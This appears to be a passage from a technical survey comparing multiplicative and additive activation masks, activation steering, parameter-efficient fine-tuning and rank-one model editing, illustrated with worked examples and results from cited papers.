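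Across five reasoning and mathematics tasks, AUSteer raised the average accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 78.21% to 83.96%. When Feng and colleagues added a constant to each chosen activation instead of multiplying it, the average fell to 82.05%. With randomly chosen activations, it was 79.08%.

This comparison favours multiplying, whereas the table from Stoehr and colleagues favours adding. Stoehr and colleagues trained their vectors for the task, while the constants in the AUSteer comparison are average differences between good and bad examples. Untrained constants are weaker, so the 1.91-point gap does not show that multiplying beats the best possible constant.

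AUSteer's rule can also move negative activations in the wrong direction. Suppose an activation is −1 for good responses and −3 for bad ones. The rule amplifies it because it is higher for good responses. A multiplier of 2 then turns −1 into −2, which is closer to the value for bad responses. Adding a positive constant would avoid this problem. The rule can also flip an activation's sign, because 1 − αr is negative whenever αr exceeds 1, although Feng and colleagues describe the rule as preserving the sign.

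### A slider for the multiplier

With a real-valued multiplier, a person can turn one component up or down and watch the prediction. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers such a slider for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The slider position m runs from −1 to 1 and changes an activation a to

a′ = a(1 + m)

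so −1 removes the component and 1 doubles it. The components are not CLIP's own neurons. They come from a sparse autoencoder, and each combines many neurons. The participants tried to correct misclassified images in two tasks. In one, text written on the image misled the model, and in the other, swapping a man for a woman shifted the predicted job towards a lower-status one.

All eight participants corrected the errors in both tasks. Seven suppressed components to do so, and only two tried amplifying any. One of those two first suppressed the components for text, which cut a wrong "zebra" prediction from 72% to 11%, and then amplified the ones for bananas until "banana" reached 80%. The interface ranks components by how much they contribute to the wrong prediction, which may have encouraged participants to suppress them. For language models, however, Feng and colleagues report that promoting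 useful activations consistently worked better than suppressing unhelpful ones.

One participant fixed the text problem on the fourth attempt without identifying either the problem or the component responsible. People who can adjust a mask value and see the result instantly can find a working edit by trial and error, so a successful edit is weak evidence that they understand the model. The tasks were also easy, with causes visible in the images, and each correction applied to a single image. Several participants warned that such a fix might not work on other images or might have side effects.

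### The same formula as a way to fine-tune

Researchers use the mask formula to adapt pretrained models to new tasks, an approach called parameter-efficient fine-tuning. They train the multipliers and constants on labelled examples and keep the original weights fixed. They want better accuracy on a whole task, so they usually apply the formula at many layers and don't try to limit how many neurons they edit.

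SSF, a method by Lian and colleagues, scales and shifts the output of nearly every operation in an image classifier. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, it reached 93.99% accuracy by training 0.28 million parameters, while full fine-tuning reached 93.82% by training all 86 million. SSF also trains a new output layer, but training that layer alone gave 88.70%, so it accounts for only part of the result.

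Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, used multipliers without any constants. Their method, (IA)³, scales the activations inside a language model's fully connected blocks, along with the keys and values that its attention blocks use to pass information between tokens. With 20 to 70 training examples per task, (IA)³ raised a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 64.6%, compared with 63.3% for full fine-tuning. It was the only one of ten efficient methods tested that beat full fine-tuning. Because the weights stay the same, one copy of the model can process examples from different tasks together, using each task's multipliers for its own examples.

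*Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RED, which applies both parts of the formula to the output of each fully connected block. *ReFT* (2024) writes RED as s × h + b and classes it as a kind of adapter, a small trainable addition to a fixed model, because it applies the same edit at every token. On the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, RED trains only 0.26 million parameters. GPT-4 preferred the RED model's answers to reference answers 81.69% of the time, against 80.93% for a fully fine-tuned model.

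Lian and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both trained their method without one half of the formula, which shows what each half contributes.

| Version | SSF on CIFAR-100 | RED, average of three language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| multipliers and constants | 93.99% | 82.4 |
| multipliers only | 93.74% | 70.0 |
| constants only | 93.49% | 81.1 |

For SSF, the multipliers seem slightly more important, but the gap is only a quarter of a point. For RED, the constants seem far more important, but almost entirely because of the two tasks with less training data. On the task with the most data, multipliers alone scored 87.2 and constants alone 87.6. A shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, because (IA)³ worked with multipliers alone on a few dozen examples. The three methods also put their multipliers at different places in the network, and none of these experiments separates the effect of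 placement from that of the formula.

### Length and direction

A list of activations has a length and a direction, like an arrow. Multiplying every activation by the same positive number changes only the length, while unequal multipliers usually change the direction too. In the tomato classifier, the direction determines the class, and the length affects only the confidence. Doubling both neurons turns (3, 2) into (6, 4), so the classifier still labels the tomato ripe, but the probability rises from 73% to 88%. Doubling only the green neuron gives (3, 4), which changes the class.

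Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) report a similar result for language models in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. They trained linear classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the activations of seven models. Classifiers given only the direction of an activation did almost as well as those given the full activation, while those given only its length did little better than guessing.

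Length still mattered for the quality of the text. Aparin and Gaintseva edited activations with the rule

y = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

where r is the original length, s is the concept's direction, and v is the part of the original direction at right angles to s, scaled to length 1. The number γ sets how closely the result lines up with the concept, and β rescales its length. (This β is a multiplier on length, unlike the β of Stoehr and colleagues.) At γ = 0.7, a strong edit, raising β from 1 to 1.2 improved perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Scores on the target concept stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across all the lengths tested. They suggest that a longer vector leaves more room for other information once the concept takes up a large share of it, though they did not test this explanation directly. They edited only one layer in each model and tried only four values of β, from 0.9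 to 1.2.

Stoehr and colleagues could flip an answer by scaling whole vectors, even if length carries so little about a concept, because a transformer adds the output of each block to a running total. If the total is (1, 0) and a block adds (0, 1), the sum is (1, 1). Doubling the block's output makes the sum (1, 2), which points in a different direction. Changing only the length of one block's output therefore changes the direction of the total passed to the next block.

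### Overfitting and readability

One could object that real-valued masks are flexible enough to overfit the training data, and that a list of decimals is harder to read than a list of neurons to switch off.

The fine-tuning results partly address the concern about overfitting. SSF averaged 73.10% on 19 image tasks with 1,000 training images each, while full fine-tuning averaged 65.57%. On ImageNet, with more than a million training images, full fine-tuning was slightly ahead, 83.58% to 83.10%. One would expect this pattern if a scale-and-shift mask overfits less than full fine-tuning when data are scarce. The results don't show that a real-valued mask overfits less than a binary one, which has even less freedom, and none of these papers compares the two on equal terms. AURA avoids most of the risk because it sets each multiplier with a formula instead of training it to minimize a loss.

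A mask is easier to read when fewer of its multipliers differ from 1. An ordinary ℓ1 penalty on the multipliers would push them towards 0, which switches neurons off. Stoehr and colleagues instead penalize α, the multiplier's distance from 1 at full strength, so locations that don't matter stay unedited. AUSteer lets at most 100 multipliers differ from 1. Masks trained for fine-tuning have no such restriction. RED, for example, learns 0.26 million numbers for Llama 2, too many to read as an explanation.

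Even a single multiplier is easy to misunderstand. Only one of the eight participants in the slider study understood that the slider multiplied an activation. Four thought it adjusted weights, which is close to right because folding the multiplier into the weights has the same effect. One also cannot rank neurons by their multipliers, because halving an activation of 10 removes 5 while halving an activation of 0.1 removes 0.05, and the next layer may give the two neurons very different weights. As with a binary mask, resetting each entry to 1 in turn gives a fairer comparison.

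## Additive masks and activation steering

Activation steering usually leaves the multipliers alone and uses only the additive half of the mask. It takes a steering vector v, scales it by a strength α and adds it to the activations at one layer:

z̄ = z + αv

In mask notation, activation steering sets μ× to a vector of ones and μ+ to αv. It adds the same vector to the activations for every input. In a language model, people usually add it to the residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output, and repeat this for each new token.

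Adding a vector, unlike multiplying by a mask, does not depend on the choice of axes. If an orthogonal matrix Q mixes the activations, then Qz + αQv = Q(z + αv), so the edit is still an addition, with Qv in place of v. Deleting one neuron, by contrast, is no longer a mask once the activations are mixed. Steering can therefore work in the residual stream, where no activation function singles out individual neurons. The drawback is that a steering vector typically has a non-zero entry for every neuron, so nobody can read it as a short list of neurons.

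### The difference of means

The most common steering vector comes from two sets of inputs. The target inputs show the wanted behaviour and the source inputs do not. Pair them up, and let tᵢ and sᵢ be the activations for pair i. We want one vector v that brings every sᵢ as close as possible to its tᵢ, so we minimize

Σᵢ ‖sᵢ + v − tᵢ‖²

Setting the gradient to zero gives

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (tᵢ − sᵢ) = mean(t) − mean(s)

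The pairing does not affect the vector, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. At strength 1, adding the vector moves the average source activation exactly onto the average target activation, though the activation for any single input may land elsewhere.

Earlier researchers had added "smile" vectors inside image generators and done arithmetic on word vectors, and the first steering vectors for language models came from gradient descent. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, computed steering vectors without training. They ran a model on a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the scaled difference to the model's activations as it processed a new prompt. After "I hate you because", the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

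The two prompts in a pair also differ in ways unrelated to the behaviour, so Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) averages over many pairs to cancel those differences. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example about impatience. The question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. One copy ends with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient answer, and CAA takes the difference between their activations at that letter. Braun averages 250 such differences for each behaviour.

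In the produce classifier, the average activations are (3, 0, 1.33) for the three apples and (0, 2.67, 1) for the three bananas, so the vector from apple to banana is (−3, 2.67, −0.33). Adding this vector at strength 1 lowers every item's apple logit by 6, raises its banana logit by 5.33 and lowers its chili logit by 0.33.

| Strength | Apples that become bananas | Chilis that become bananas |
|---|---|---|
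| 0.5 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.75 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

No steering strength works as well as the earlier mask B, which converted two apples but misclassified one chili. The vector was built without the chilis, but it raises their banana logits as much as it raises those of the apples.

### Steering a digit classifier

An informal experiment applied the single-pair recipe to a real classifier and found the same problem on a larger scale. The classifier was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons and an average loss of about 0.09 on the MNIST digits. The vector "a minus b" was the activations for the first training image of digit a minus those for the first training image of digit b. The experimenter tested all 90 pairs of different digits at strength 1.

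As intended, the vectors made the network less likely to answer b and more likely to answer a on images of b. But when added at the first hidden layer, they also raised the loss on the other nine digits, which should not have changed, to an average of 8.2. (The experimenter's figure of about 7.4 includes ten cases in which a and b are the same digit and the vector is zero.) Of the 90 vectors, 68 raised the loss above 2.3, which is the loss of a network that gives every digit a probability of 10%. The losses ranged from 0.6 for the vector 9 minus 7 to 26.7 for 5 minus 2.

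The experimenter also tried the vector "3 minus 1" at five positions:

| Position | Loss on digits other than 1 |
|---|---|
| first hidden layer, before the ReLU | 7.80 |
| first hidden layer, after the ReLU | 12.69 |
| second hidden layer, before the ReLU | 12.69 |
| second hidden layer, after the ReLU | 17.01 |
| output logits | 17.01 |

The values repeat because only a linear step, W z + b, lies between one ReLU and the next. Adding v to z gives W(z + v) + b = (W z + b) + W v. The term W v is exactly the difference vector for the next position, so the two edits are the same. An additive mask on the last hidden layer therefore only adds a fixed number to each class's logit, whatever the image.

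These results are evidence against one crude method more than against additive masks in general. A vector computed from two images encodes their slant and thickness as well as their class. The experiment did not include class averages or lower strengths, either of which might have disrupted fewer of the other digits.

### Matching the spread as well as the mean

A shift moves the average and leaves the spread unchanged. If a neuron varies a lot on source inputs and little on target inputs, the shifted values will be too spread out. Activation transport corrects this by using both halves of the mask. For each neuron it sets

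μ× = σ_target / σ_source

μ+ = mean_target − μ× · mean_source

where σ is the standard deviation. Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2026), in *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation*, use this map under the name "diagonal ACT".

Suppose a neuron has a mean of 4 and a spread of 2 on source inputs, and a mean of 1 and a spread of 1 on target inputs. Matching both the mean and the spread requires multiplying the activation by 1/2 and adding 1 − 2 = −1. A plain shift, which matches only the mean, subtracts 3.

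| Activation | Transport | Plain shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 |

An activation of 6 is one standard deviation above the source mean. Transport turns it into 2, which is one standard deviation above the target mean. The shift turns it into 3, which is two standard deviations above the target mean. The shift also turns 2 into −1, which a ReLU neuron never outputs.

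Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*. Their version, Linear-AcT, fits the multiplier slightly differently. It sorts the source values and the target values, pairs them in order, and fits a least-squares line to the pairs. The slope is σ_target / σ_source times the correlation between the two sorted lists. If the two distributions have the same shape, the correlation is 1 and the two formulas give the same multiplier.

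They also make the strength easier to interpret. A setting λ mixes the old activation with the transported one, (1 − λ)a + λT(a), so 0 changes nothing and 1 applies the full map. For the neuron above, λ = 0.5 turns 6 into 4. The result is still a mask, with a multiplier of 0.75 and a constant of −0.5. (When the aim is to remove a concept, Linear-AcT leaves alone any activation outside the range it saw in the source data, so one pair of numbers no longer describes the whole rule.)

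Rodríguez and colleagues rewrite eight earlier methods as a multiplier and a constant for each activation. Six of the eight, including Activation Addition and CAA, have a multiplier of 1, so the experiments test whether changing the multiplier helps. The table compares the full map with a plain difference-of-means shift and with AURA, which only multiplies. Toxicity is the percentage of continuations that a classifier rated toxic, and truthfulness is accuracy on the multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

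| Edit | Toxicity, Gemma 2 2B | Toxicity, Llama 3 8B | Truthfulness, Gemma 2 2B | Truthfulness, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.17 | 5.80 | 21.05 | 25.46 |
| AURA | 2.12 | 1.90 | 21.20 | 25.34 |
| plain shift | 0.54 | 1.38 | 25.07 | 32.88 |
| full map | 0.56 | 1.35 | 26.00 | 33.22 |

On toxicity, the shift and the full map are indistinguishable. On truthfulness, the full map scores less than one percentage point higher. The full map also didn't preserve the model's other abilities any better. In the toxicity tests on Gemma, it lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 1.8 points, while the shift lowered it by 1.5. The shift produced nearly all of the improvement in these experiments, although there are good reasons to correct the spread too.

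The full map's clearer benefit is that it makes the strength easier to choose. When Rodríguez and colleagues tried to make Gemma write about concepts such as football or clouds, the full map worked best near λ = 1, as the theory predicts, and a judge model found the concept in 87% of the texts. The plain shift worked best at about 2.5 and an older method at about 5. The full map also had its strongest effect on image generators at λ = 1. In one generator, it raised the share of pictures in a requested style from about 12% to about 95%.

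Even at full strength, transport cannot change the correlation between two neurons, because it only multiplies each neuron's activation by a positive number and adds a constant. If two neurons rise together on source inputs but move in opposite directions on target inputs, transport will match each neuron's mean and spread to the target, but the two will still rise together.

### Steering that no mask can copy

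Changing how neurons vary together takes an edit that mixes them, and several steering methods do this. The simplest is projection, which removes a concept by removing whatever part of the activations lies along its direction. If s is the direction, with length 1, the edit is

z̄ = z − (z · s) s

If s points along a single neuron, projection deletes that neuron, which a binary mask can do. For any other direction, each neuron's new value depends on the others.

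Suppose a layer has two neurons and s is the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2. Projecting out s turns (3, 1) into (1, −1) and (3, 5) into (−1, 1). Neuron 1 starts at 3 in both cases but must end at 1 in the first and −1 in the second, which no mask can do.

A mask might seem able to reach the same goal by another route, but it can't. To leave nothing along the diagonal, the two masked values must add up to zero for every input:

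m₁z₁ + m₂z₂ + c₁ + c₂ = 0

If z₁ and z₂ can vary freely, this requires m₁ = m₂ = 0, which removes everything else the two neurons carried. A steering vector does slightly better. Subtracting (3, 3) turns the two inputs into (0, −2) and (0, 2), whose components along the diagonal average to zero. But the inputs still differ along the diagonal, and later layers can use that difference.

Rotations also mix neurons. A quarter turn sends (z₁, z₂) to (−z₂, z₁), so each neuron's new value depends only on the other's old value. The most general edit in this family is the affine map z̄ = Az + b, where A can be any matrix. A mask is the special case where A is diagonal.

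*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) uses a full affine map to turn one concept into another. It uses the map that changes the activations least on average while giving the source concept the statistical relationship with the activations that the target concept had. The usual alternative is a reflection, which subtracts the part along s twice instead of once. A reflection works in both directions, so it also turns the target concept into the source.

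Gaintseva and colleagues tried to make the image generator SDXL turn horses into motorcycles. The scores in the table measure how well the images match the word "motorcycle".

| Edit | Prompts for a horse | Prompts for a motorcycle |
|---|---|---|
| none | 49.1 | 70.7 |
| reflection | 69.5 | 52.9 |
| MidSteer | 68.7 | 70.7 |

MidSteer and the reflection both turned horses into motorcycles. The reflection also turned motorcycles into horses, while MidSteer left motorcycles unchanged. MidSteer serves the same purpose as a "class k₁ to class k₂" mask, but does not require the two classes to be neighbours in a tree. It needs more data than a mean difference because it requires an estimate of how the activations vary together, which Gaintseva and colleagues made from 50,000 samples. They did not compare MidSteer with a plain shift or an elementwise mask, so the size of any advantage over a mask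 is unknown.

### When steering vectors fail

Early steering results were reported as averages, which made them look more reliable than they were. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) was the first study to measure the effect on each example separately. It found that some concepts could not be steered at all and that some vectors produced the opposite of the intended behaviour. In Braun's tests of Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, the vectors shifted the model toward the wanted answer on average, but away from it in about a third of the examples. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

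Braun compared seven kinds of prompts for building the vectors, some with instructions or worked examples. None was clearly better than the others, although the resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences tᵢ − sᵢ pointed the same way, and when the source and target activations overlapped little along the steering vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also finds a consistent link between separation and steerability across several model families.

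Examples that need different changes would also be a problem for a mask. If one input needs a neuron's activation to rise and another needs it to fall, no single added constant suits both. A multiplier helps only if the required change is proportional to the activation.

**Overlap along the steering vector** is less certain to apply to masks. For some behaviours that were hard to steer, Braun found that the two groups overlapped along the difference of means but could be separated along another direction. A mask trained by gradient descent isn't tied to the difference of means, so it might find a better edit. But a direction that separates two groups doesn't necessarily control the output, as the failed masks from the sparse linear classifier on VGG16 showed.

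**The wrong strength** is the most visible cause of failure. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.42 million steered responses from three small language models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. They counted a response as a success if it showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. The success rate rose and then fell as the strength increased, because weak vectors had no effect and strong ones produced nonsense. Difference-of-means vectors succeeded 16% to 22% of the time, depending on the model. That figure appears to average over every strength tried, including those too weak or too strong to work, so a well-chosen strength would do better. But the useful range differed widely between concepts, and for some it was very narrow.

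*Why Steering Works (2026)* attributes the decline at high strengths to large shifts that push activations out of the small region they naturally occupy. Later layers can no longer process the shifted activations reliably. The paper assumes this instead of proving it, but the same reasoning applies to any mask with large constants, including the tree-derived ones. A binary mask has no strength to set, although deleting too many neurons could do similar damage.

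**Other failures depend on the prompt or the layer.** In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), between 30% and 90% of failures, depending on the model family, involved prompts whose activations pointed away from the concept. The paper interprets this to mean that the model does not represent the concept for those prompts. If so, a mask would also work poorly on them, because it would have nothing to amplify. Another 10% to 27% of failures occurred at layers where the network was very sensitive to small changes and steering had almost no intended effect. A mask at the same layers would probably be affected by the same sensitivity.

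*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* reports that much of the unreliability of steering vectors came from vectors that worked better when the right answer was a particular word or stood in a particular position. This bias is specific to multiple-choice tests, so it would not affect a mask on an image classifier. It could affect a mask on a language model if someone builds or tests the mask with multiple-choice questions.

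Even a vector that works may reduce accuracy too much elsewhere. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested CAA on four language models and seven behaviours. Raj chose the strongest setting that stayed within a limit on lost accuracy, then tested it unchanged on new questions. A setting passed if it changed the behaviour and again stayed within the limit.

| Largest loss allowed on any of three benchmarks | Settings that passed on new data |
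|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 37.5% |
| 3 percentage points | 72.7% |
| 5 percentage points | 76.8% |

The side effects were harder to predict than the changes in behaviour, which carried over well to new data. The one-point test is also very strict, because Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit. An edit that changed a few per cent of the answers, equally often for better and for worse, could fail from sampling noise alone. Raj's vectors clearly outperformed random vectors of the same length.

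A steering vector works less well on a new task or in combination with other vectors. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors built from prompts about writing style. Their effect dropped significantly when the model summarized texts or wrote emails. As the number of combined vectors rose to four, the text showed the intended traits less and became less coherent. Masks that share a layer would conflict similarly, as the combined masks for several tree nodes did.

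For language models, prompting often works better than activation steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. No activation steering method produced more of the target concept than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects. The methods included at least one multiplicative mask, AUSteer, which scales individual activations. Steering's strength could be adjusted, however, which allowed stronger effects than the prompt achieved. Prompting is not an option for conventional image classifiers, because they don't take instructions.

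## When a mask equals a change of weights, and how it compares with model editing

A mask leaves every weight as it was, but an ordinary change of weights can often have exactly the same effect. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix W and adds a bias b. With the mask in place, it computes

W(μ× ⊙ z + μ+) + b = (W diag(μ×)) z + (b + Wμ+)

where diag(μ×) is a matrix with the multipliers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The right-hand side is a layer with new weights, a new bias and no mask. Folding a mask means replacing it with these new values. Every weight that leaves a neuron gets multiplied by that neuron's multiplier, and the constants move into the bias.

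Take a neuron in the next layer with weights (2, −1) and a bias of 0.5, and let z = (3, 4), μ× = (0.5, 1) and μ+ = (0, 1). The mask changes the activations to (1.5, 5), so the neuron's total is 3 − 5 + 0.5 = −1.5. Folding the mask into the weights and bias gives weights of (1, −1) and a bias of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The total is then 3 − 4 − 0.5 = −1.5, as before. The two versions agree for every other z too.

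The VGG16 and LeNet5 masks fold in this way because they sit just before a dense (fully connected) layer. In VGG16, each multiplier rescales 4,096 weights. "Weights unchanged" therefore describes only how the program runs. The masked network computes the same function as one with altered weights, so someone who could only submit images and read predictions could not tell them apart. The difference matters for detecting tampering, because Hada and colleagues present their masks as a new kind of adversarial attack. Comparing the stored weights with a trusted copy would reveal a folded mask but miss one that a program applies at run time.

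Folding also shows that the constants in an additive mask are not unique. For the neuron above, adding 1 to the second activation lowers the total by 1, and so does subtracting 0.5 from the first. In VGG16, 8,192 constants feed into only 4,096 biases, so infinitely many additive masks have the same effect. A large constant on a neuron is therefore weak evidence that the neuron matters.

### Where folding fails

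Folding requires a fixed mask and a next layer that takes weighted sums of the masked activations. It fails, at least in part, in these cases:

- The mask depends on the input. A single weight matrix cannot reproduce multipliers that change from one image to the next.
- Several layers read the same activations. Each of them then needs its own folded weights. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, do this for the three matrices through which an attention block reads its input. But a skip connection, which carries activations past a block unaltered, has no weights to change.
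- A nonlinear step comes between the mask and the next weights. Max pooling, for example, keeps only the largest of several activations. It turns both (3, 2) and (3, 0) into 3. With multipliers of 0.5 and 1 before the pooling, the results are 2 and 1.5. Later weights cannot reproduce that difference, because without the mask they receive a 3 in both cases.
- The next layer has no bias. The multipliers still fold, but the constants have nowhere to go unless someone adds a bias.
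- The next layer is convolutional and the mask varies by position. A convolutional layer uses the same weights everywhere in the image, so it cannot absorb a different multiplier for each corner.

Sometimes one can fold the mask into the layer that produces the activations. If the multiplier m is zero or positive, then m · ReLU(t) = ReLU(m · t), so scaling a neuron's incoming weights and bias by m scales its output for every later layer. Negative multipliers and added constants cannot be moved inside the ReLU in this way.

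Adding a constant vector to a transformer's residual stream is easier to write as a change of weights. Each block adds its output to the stream, so adding a vector v after a block is the same as adding v to the bias of the block's last layer. Ordinary activation steering can therefore also be written as a change of weights if it adds the same vector at every token, but not if it adds the vector only at the tokens the model generates.

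### Writing a new rule into the weights

Most model-editing methods change weights in ways that no mask can match. A common approach treats a layer as a memory that maps one vector, the key, to another, the value. To make a layer with weights W return a new value v* for the key k, one adds the matrix

Δ = (v* − Wk) kᵀ / ‖k‖²

to W. This is a rank-one update, meaning that every column of Δ is a multiple of the same vector. For any other activations z, the update changes the layer's output by (v* − Wk)(k · z)/‖k‖². The direction of the change is fixed, and its size depends on how closely z lines up with k. Activations at right angles to the key produce the same output as before.

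In the produce classifier, the apple at x = (3, 1) has activations (2, 0, 1) and logits (4, 0, 1). An edit with these activations as the key and (0, 4, 1) as the new value changes its predicted class to banana. The edit also changes the other two apples to bananas and leaves the other six predictions unchanged. The chilis keep their class by a fairly small margin. The smallest chili now has a banana logit of 0.8 and a chili logit of 1.

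No mask can make the apple at (3, 1) a banana and keep the smallest chili, with activations (0, 0, 1), a chili. The two items differ only in neuron 1, which connects only to the apple logit, so under any mask the apple has the same banana and chili logits as the chili. The rank-one edit succeeds because it adds a connection from neuron 1 to the banana output, where the original weight was zero, while a mask can only rescale existing connections.

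Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used rank-one updates to change facts in language models. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), works as follows:

1. Find the activations that are decisive for factual predictions. Meng and colleagues traced them to fully connected blocks in the middle layers, at the words that name the subject.
2. Choose one such block. Take the input to its last weight matrix at the subject's last token as the key.
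3. Use gradient descent to find a value that makes the model give the new answer. In an example from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), the answer changes from "France" to "England".
4. Add the rank-one update that maps the key to this value.

The procedure also samples inputs whose outputs should stay the same, according to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024). Meng and colleagues found that, on a set of difficult false statements, ROME both generalized to related prompts and left other facts unchanged, while other methods did one at the expense of the other. Its successor, MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), makes many edits at once.

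Shortly before ROME, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to image classifiers in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*. They wanted a VGG16 network to recognise vehicles on snowy roads, so they took one photograph of a police van and pasted a snow texture over the road. They used the activations at the snow, just before a chosen layer, as the keys, and the activations at the original road, just after that layer, as the values. They also used statistics of other keys to keep the update from disturbing unrelated inputs.

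The edited network made fewer errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow. Fine-tuning on the same example did not help. Santurkar and colleagues checked for side effects on 246 ordinary ImageNet photographs that contain snow. Accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three photographs. More predictions could have changed, since new errors and new corrections cancel in that figure.

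They also edited CLIP, which had labelled household objects as iPods when someone stuck paper with the word "iPod" on them. An edit that used one example to map the written word to a blank area corrected all of these errors in their tests. Fine-tuning the later layers corrected many of them, but it also made the model associate the word with the class in the training example or do worse on real iPods.

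These edits target a concept in images of any class, whereas the masks of Hada and colleagues target classes. A "snow to road" edit would be hard to express as a mask unless particular neurons represented snow.

| | Mask | Rank-one weight edit |
|---|---|---|
| What it can change | the strength and baseline of each neuron | any connection in the layer, including those with zero weight |
| Which inputs it affects most | those that activate the rescaled neurons, plus all inputs if it adds constants | those whose activations line up with the key |
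| How to undo it | stop applying it | subtract the same matrix |
| Extra work per prediction | one multiplication and one addition per neuron, or none after folding | none |
| What one must know first | which neurons to change, and by how much | the layer, the key and the desired value |

Masking's advantage over model editing in reversibility is smaller than it looks. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning as hard to reverse and steering as easy, but anyone who keeps a copy of a rank-one update can subtract it. A binary mask folded into the weights is harder to undo from the weights alone, because it replaces whole columns with zeros, and restoring them requires a saved copy of the original weights.

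A mask also takes little computation. In VGG16 it adds 8,192 multiplications and 8,192 additions, while the next layer alone performs more than 33 million multiplications. The bigger problem is compatibility with inference software. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steer2Edit* that fast inference systems typically expect a fixed sequence of computations, and changing activations midway breaks it. They concede that more engineering could solve this.

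### Three ways to suppress a class

Flovik compared a scaled-weight edit, a steering vector and a rank-one update on the same task, which was to stop ResNet-18 from recognising one of ten classes. His own method, SALVE, begins by training a sparse autoencoder on the 512 activations that enter the network's last layer. For each class, he picks the feature that responds most strongly on average. If neuron j has a share cⱼ in that feature, SALVE changes the weight from neuron j to class i to

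wᵢⱼ · max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|)

where α is the strength. To strengthen a feature instead, the minus sign becomes a plus. The factor does not depend on i, so SALVE's edit is a folded real-valued mask with multipliers max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|), although Flovik presents it as fundamentally different from changing activations.

The steering vector subtracts a multiple of the same feature's direction from the activations. The rank-one update, adapted from ROME, uses the activations for one image of the suppressed class as its key and that image's logits, with the class's own logit set to −10, as its value. This update mainly changes the row of the weight matrix that holds the weights into the suppressed class. A mask cannot change one class's weights alone, because it scales a neuron's weights into all ten classes by the same factor.

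On the church class, the steering vector and the rank-one update did about as well as SALVE. Both reduced accuracy on that class to nearly zero and had little effect on the others. Flovik also tried the scaled-weight edit on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and got a similar result. He did not report results for the other two edits on that network.

Flovik lists permanence and the absence of extra computation at run time as advantages of SALVE over steering. In this experiment, however, the steering vector could have been just as permanent, because it is added right before the last layer and its effect could be included in the ten output biases.

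The similar outcomes also provide little evidence about which edit is better, because suppressing a class is easy at this point in the network. Subtracting a large number from the church bias would stop the network from ever predicting "church" without changing any other prediction. An experiment that required turning one class into another, or that edited an earlier layer, would distinguish the methods better.

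Side effects appeared on CIFAR-100, a harder data set on which ResNet-18 reached about 80% accuracy. Many of the autoencoder's features responded to several related classes, such as babies, boys and girls. Suppressing the feature for aquarium fish had limited off-target effects at moderate strengths and larger ones at high strengths. The steering vector built from the same feature behaved almost identically. Flovik concludes that feature quality mattered more than the choice of edit, which is reasonable for these two edits.

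### How strong the edit must be

Flovik also raised α gradually and measured accuracy at each step. Accuracy on churches stayed level at first and then dropped sharply, while accuracy on the other classes stayed high. Training the autoencoder ten times with different random starts gave different features but nearly identical accuracy curves. Classes differed in how much suppression it took to lower their accuracy, and these differences were larger in the vision transformer.

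To measure this for a single image, he defines a critical threshold, α_crit. It is the smallest α at which the correct class's logit, leaving out its bias, falls to zero. If no multiplier has reached zero yet, the logit falls in a straight line, which gives the estimate

α_crit ≈ Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ / Σⱼ |cⱼ|wᵢⱼxⱼ

where xⱼ is the activation of neuron j. Suppose two neurons contribute 6 and 2 to the church logit and have shares of 0.5 and 0.1 in the church feature. The estimate is 8 / (3 + 0.2) = 2.5. But the first neuron's multiplier reaches zero at α = 2 and can fall no further. The second neuron keeps the logit above zero until α = 10, so the estimate is much too low. Flovik found that the estimate was fairly accurate for ResNet-18 and far too low for the vision transformer, where many multipliers had reached zero before the logit did.

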